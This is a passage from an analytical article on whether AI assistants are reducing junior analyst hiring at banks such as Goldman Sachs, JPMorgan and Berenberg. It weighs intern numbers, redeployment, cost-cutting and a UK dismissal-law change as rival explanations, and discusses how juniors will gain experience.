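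Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said that AI would "probably" reduce the number of people the bank hires in the coming years, according to Lichtenberg (2026). In July, finance chief Denis Coleman told investors that it was not the moment for a "structural rework" of the workforce. The two statements are compatible because Solomon was describing the next few years and Coleman the present.

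Bank of America planned to take on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits in June while keeping its total headcount flat, according to Dong's *全球大行正“达成共识”*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. It can do both because people leave a large bank every year and graduates can replace them. Keeping headcount flat would leave less room for graduates if fewer people left, or if the bank preferred to replace leavers with experienced staff.

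In July, Crosman (2026) reported in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. Hiring freezes attract less attention than layoffs but can close the same entry-level posts.

| Who and when | Claim | Kind of claim | Work named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, 2024 | Considering cuts of two-thirds to analyst classes | Plan, reported by the press | Pitchbooks and similar tasks |
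| Heads of JPMorgan, Citigroup and Standard Chartered, December 2025 to May 2026 | AI will replace some jobs | Opinion | None |
| Jamie Dimon, May 2026 | JPMorgan will probably hire fewer bankers and more AI specialists | Forecast | None |
| Debasish Patnaik of McKinsey, June 2026 | Banks are cutting junior analyst classes by up to two-thirds | Number from a consultant, without named banks | None |
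| David Solomon, June 2026 | Goldman Sachs will probably hire fewer people | Forecast | None |
| Bank of America, June 2026 | 2,000 interns and 2,000 full-time recruits, with flat headcount | Numbers for the intake, a plan for headcount | None |
| Unnamed banks, July 2026 | Hiring freezes in some areas | Press report | Operations and analyst jobs |
| Jamie Dimon, July 2026 | AI cut jobs by 30% to 40% in some units | Number, without named units | None |
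| Berenberg, November 2026 | About 30 of 100 equity research staff cut | Number from the press, with a statement by the bank | Research |

### How many juniors banks take

Goldman's intern numbers are the longest public series. eFinancialCareers reported that the bank had 3,150 summer interns in 2018 and 2,850 in 2020. Its article *Investment banks' graduate acceptance rates will soon hit 0.1%* gives 3,000 places for 2022, 2,700 for 2024 and 2,600 for 2025. Goldman had 2,500 interns in 2026. Some of these counts may also include graduate posts, so small differences between years mean little.

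On these figures, the intake fell by about 17% between 2022 and 2026. Of the 500 places lost, 300 had gone by 2024, when assistants were much weaker. If AI were driving the decline, the decline should have accelerated as the models improved. A cut of two-thirds from the 2024 level would have left only 900 places.

Getting a place has become much harder, but mainly because more people apply. Goldman had 236,000 applicants in 2022 and 360,000 in 2025, and its acceptance rate fell from 1.27% to 0.72%. Had it kept all 3,000 places, the rate would still have fallen to

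3,000 / 360,000 ≈ 0.83%

so about four-fifths of the drop came from the extra applicants. Students' accounts of a brutal job market can therefore be accurate even at banks that have hardly changed their intakes.

Intern numbers also don't show how many interns get permanent jobs. A bank can take the same number of interns and make half as many permanent offers. In eFinancialCareers' *Banking MDs have cautionary words for interns*, an anonymous managing director said the 2026 interns would be "lucky to get an offer at all". The article's headline quotes a prediction of one junior per managing director. Davies wrote in November, in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs*, that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry, but gave no figures. The number of permanent offers to this year's interns would be the most useful evidence.

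### Cutting a team without cutting the bank

A bank's total headcount is a poor guide to its junior hiring. On JPMorgan's July earnings call, Dimon said that AI had reduced jobs by 30% to 40% in some units, and that most of the people affected had been offered other positions (The Next Web, *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*). Yet the bank's total headcount had risen by 1% in a year, according to *'Agentflation'* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026), a newsletter on banks' use of AI.

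Dimon presents this redeployment as a reason for calm. *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026) quotes him telling people to stop being "breathless" about job losses. In February, Business Today (2026) reported that JPMorgan was expanding its programmes for moving displaced staff. But redeployment protects existing employees partly by giving them jobs that new hires would otherwise have got. If a bank moves an operations clerk into a vacancy that would have gone to a graduate, nobody loses a job, but the bank hires one fewer junior.

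The bank's own numbers also show how much reported time can disappear without any effect on staffing. In a February transcript from JPMorganChase, Dimon said that 150,000 people used its in-house language model every week and thought they saved four hours each. That comes to

150,000 × 4 / 40 = 15,000

full-time posts, or about 5% of the bank's workforce of just over 300,000. Dimon said that the bank did not see those hours as reduced headcount. Employees may have overestimated the saving, as they often do, or spent the time on other work.

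Total headcount figures for large US banks are mixed. The six largest shed 15,000 employees in the first quarter of 2026 while their combined profits rose by 18%, and The Next Web's *Wall Street’s six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs* reports that chief executives credited AI. But of the eight large US banks that had reported results by mid-July, Mousavizadeh and Ayles found that four had more staff than a year earlier and four had fewer. Wells Fargo had cut 7% of its workforce, yet said it was still adding investment bankers, traders and advisers. These totals include branches and call centres, so even a large change may have nothing to do with analysts.

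Berenberg let go about 40 people on 5 November, including 30 in equity research, according to Butcher (2026), in *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research*. A spokesperson said that the bank was integrating AI into its research and adjusting "team structures to reflect this technological evolution". The statement is unusually direct for a bank, and it concerns the job that document-analysis assistants are best suited to, but the bank did not say which tasks the software had taken over or how many of the 30 were juniors. A headhunter told Butcher that AI would make things tougher for juniors and that seniors would have an easier time in 2027.

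### Would the jobs have gone anyway?

Intern numbers at banks tend to move with business needs, according to a person familiar with Wall Street hiring quoted in the Financial Times's *US graduates face cut-throat job market as companies scrap internships*. Business was strong in the first half of 2026. JPMorgan and Goldman both reported record earnings in July, according to Osmonbekov (2026), and JPMorgan's investment banking fees were 30% higher than a year earlier. Weak business is therefore a poor explanation for any smaller intake that summer, although banks choose many of their interns well in advance and may have been more cautious when they did so.

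By autumn the outlook had worsened. In *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts*, Butcher describes a smaller backlog of deals at Goldman, a slower pipeline at JPMorgan and lower expected fees at Citi. Several European banks were also finishing cost-cutting programmes. Barclays expected to spend about $400 million in the fourth quarter on measures that included cutting 5,000 jobs, 60% of them in support functions. A bank in this position might well cut juniors regardless of AI.

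London banks had another reason to cut jobs before the end of the year, because the UK will remove its cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, currently about £124,000, from January 2027. Butcher's *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* cites a Reuters report in which six lawyers described a "sharp increase" in job cuts in financial services before Christmas. Banks were also moving jobs to countries where dismissing people is easier. Berenberg cut its London research team in November, eight weeks before the change in the law. The change explains the timing, though AI may explain why the bank chose research.

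Earlier overhiring seems to explain less of the fall in intern hiring, at least at Goldman. Its 2022 intern class was smaller than its 2018 class and only slightly above the ten-year average of 2,900, so there was no obvious surplus to correct. The 2026 class is about 14% below that average. Full-time hiring may have been different. Interest rates also seem to matter little, since adjusting for them hardly changed the gap in the US payroll data.

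Banks' explanations are hard to rely on because banks have reasons to prefer some explanations over others. Zhao, in *“替代低价值人力资本”！华尔街AI化提速*, reports that industry observers suspect some institutions of attributing broader cost cutting to AI. Investors may be happier to hear that software has replaced staff than that a bank expects fewer deals. But JPMorgan has a reason to play down job losses from AI when it speaks to its own employees, who are more likely to adopt a tool if they don't expect it to replace them.

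Changes in output would help distinguish these causes. If Berenberg's remaining 70 analysts still cover as many companies in as much depth, AI is a more likely cause. If the bank drops a third of the companies, it has reduced its research business. Even steady coverage would not be conclusive, because the remaining staff might be working longer hours.

A bank with several similar teams could go further. Suppose its research department adopts an assistant and the number of junior posts falls from 40 to 28. Five of the 12 missing posts have moved to a cheaper city. Comparable teams without the assistant lost 10% of their juniors over the same period, after allowing for moves, which would correspond to four posts in research. That leaves

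12 − 5 − 4 = 3

posts that the assistant might explain. An announcement that AI had allowed the bank to cut 12 posts would have exaggerated its effect fourfold. To do this calculation, outsiders would need junior headcounts by team and location and the date when each team began using the assistant. The banks' public statements include none of these.

The Danish survey comes closest to such a comparison for accountants and lawyers. It found no significant effect of chatbots on early-career jobs in either profession up to 2024. Law firms that bill by the hour have a different incentive from banks. If an assistant cuts a contract review from ten hours to seven, the firm earns 30% less from that job unless it raises its rates, and it needs more clients to keep the same juniors busy.

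### Learning judgment without doing the reading

Even a bank that could do without juniors today will need experienced analysts in ten years. Patnaik predicted that graduate intakes would shrink, but expected banks to keep some juniors for this reason and called banking "an apprenticeship business". The analyst who suspected a supplier finance programme at the pump maker did so because they had seen similar accounts before. A junior who receives only the assistant's summary may never see the footnote, and so may not learn to look for it.

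The Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, asked investment professionals which jobs generative AI would affect. Toulon reports in *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not* that 74% named portfolio managers as the least likely to be affected, and nobody named them as the most exposed. Respondents considered administrative staff the most exposed, followed closely by investment analysts. The association pointed out that firms may need new ways to give future portfolio managers the experience that junior analysis used to provide.

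The survey measures opinion, and respondents may have been too optimistic about the senior jobs. But if they are right that senior jobs are safe and junior ones are exposed, the safe jobs depend on training that people currently get in the exposed ones. Toulon also cites Jeremy Leung, who manages AI products at the fund company T. Rowe Price. Leung expects a small number of highly productive analysts at one end of the profession and a more standardised research function, run largely through software, at the other. He doesn't explain how someone would move from the second group to the first.

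Individual banks have little incentive to prevent a future shortage of senior staff. Adams (2026), in *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, argues that an executive who replaces analysts in 2027 gets the savings at once and may have left by 2037, when the bank runs short of senior staff. A bank that trains juniors may also lose them to rivals that didn't. Adams coaches candidates for banking jobs, so he has an interest in banks continuing to hire, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

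### Can juniors start further up?

The usual reply is that juniors will do senior work sooner. Adams also argues this, citing an analysis of 2.4 million entry-level US jobs by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills that employers traditionally expected of senior staff, such as leadership and creativity. Adams adds that openings for "these roles" grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell by 10%.

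These figures are weaker support than they appear. The sevenfold difference compares two kinds of job and doesn't measure a change over time. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and long before ChatGPT employers probably asked for leadership more often when hiring trainee consultants than when hiring trainee warehouse staff. The growth figures start in 2019, so they include the hiring boom that followed the first year of the pandemic. Advertisements also show what employers ask for, which may differ from what new recruits do. In the payroll data, the number of young people working in exposed occupations has fallen since 2022.

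Davies doubts that there is enough senior work for all the juniors. Senior bankers are cautious about letting juniors speak in meetings, and a junior who is encouraged to develop original ideas may produce a dozen pitches that nobody reads. If a managing director has 100 client meetings a year and brings one junior to each, four juniors would attend 25 each, while a single junior would attend all 100. Juniors can therefore gain senior experience faster if the bank hires fewer of them, which weakens this reply as an argument that hiring will not fall.

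Davies thinks it more likely that juniors will take over reviewing and send an AI assistant the kind of late-night corrections they used to get from their bosses. This would give them responsibility early, but reviewing draws on knowledge they used to gain by writing the drafts. Choi and Xie warn that less experienced accountants may accept suggestions even when the software reports low confidence, and that warning applies to these juniors too.

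The experiments on learning are more encouraging than this argument, although they are short. In the Minnesota trial, law students who had help from a model later did better work without it, perhaps only because the help had left them with better notes. Help from a model also improved average results in Anand and Idan's experiment on self-teaching. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study suggests that people get better at checking with practice.

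An assistant could give juniors some kinds of experience faster than the job does. A junior who follows six companies reads 24 quarterly filings a year and might go years without seeing a supplier finance programme cause trouble. With an assistant, they could study 50 footnotes about such programmes in an afternoon. An experienced analyst would still need to plan the training, because somebody has to know that the subject is worth studying.

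None of these experiments followed people through the years it takes to become a senior analyst. A bank could learn more by randomly assigning half of a single graduate intake to read filings and build models by hand for their first six months, and giving the other half an AI assistant from the start. A year later, both groups would review the same set of drafts, some with a wrong figure and some with a missing footnote, first without AI and then with it. If the recruits who started by hand found more of the missing footnotes, the bank would have a reason to keep paying people to do some reading that software could do.
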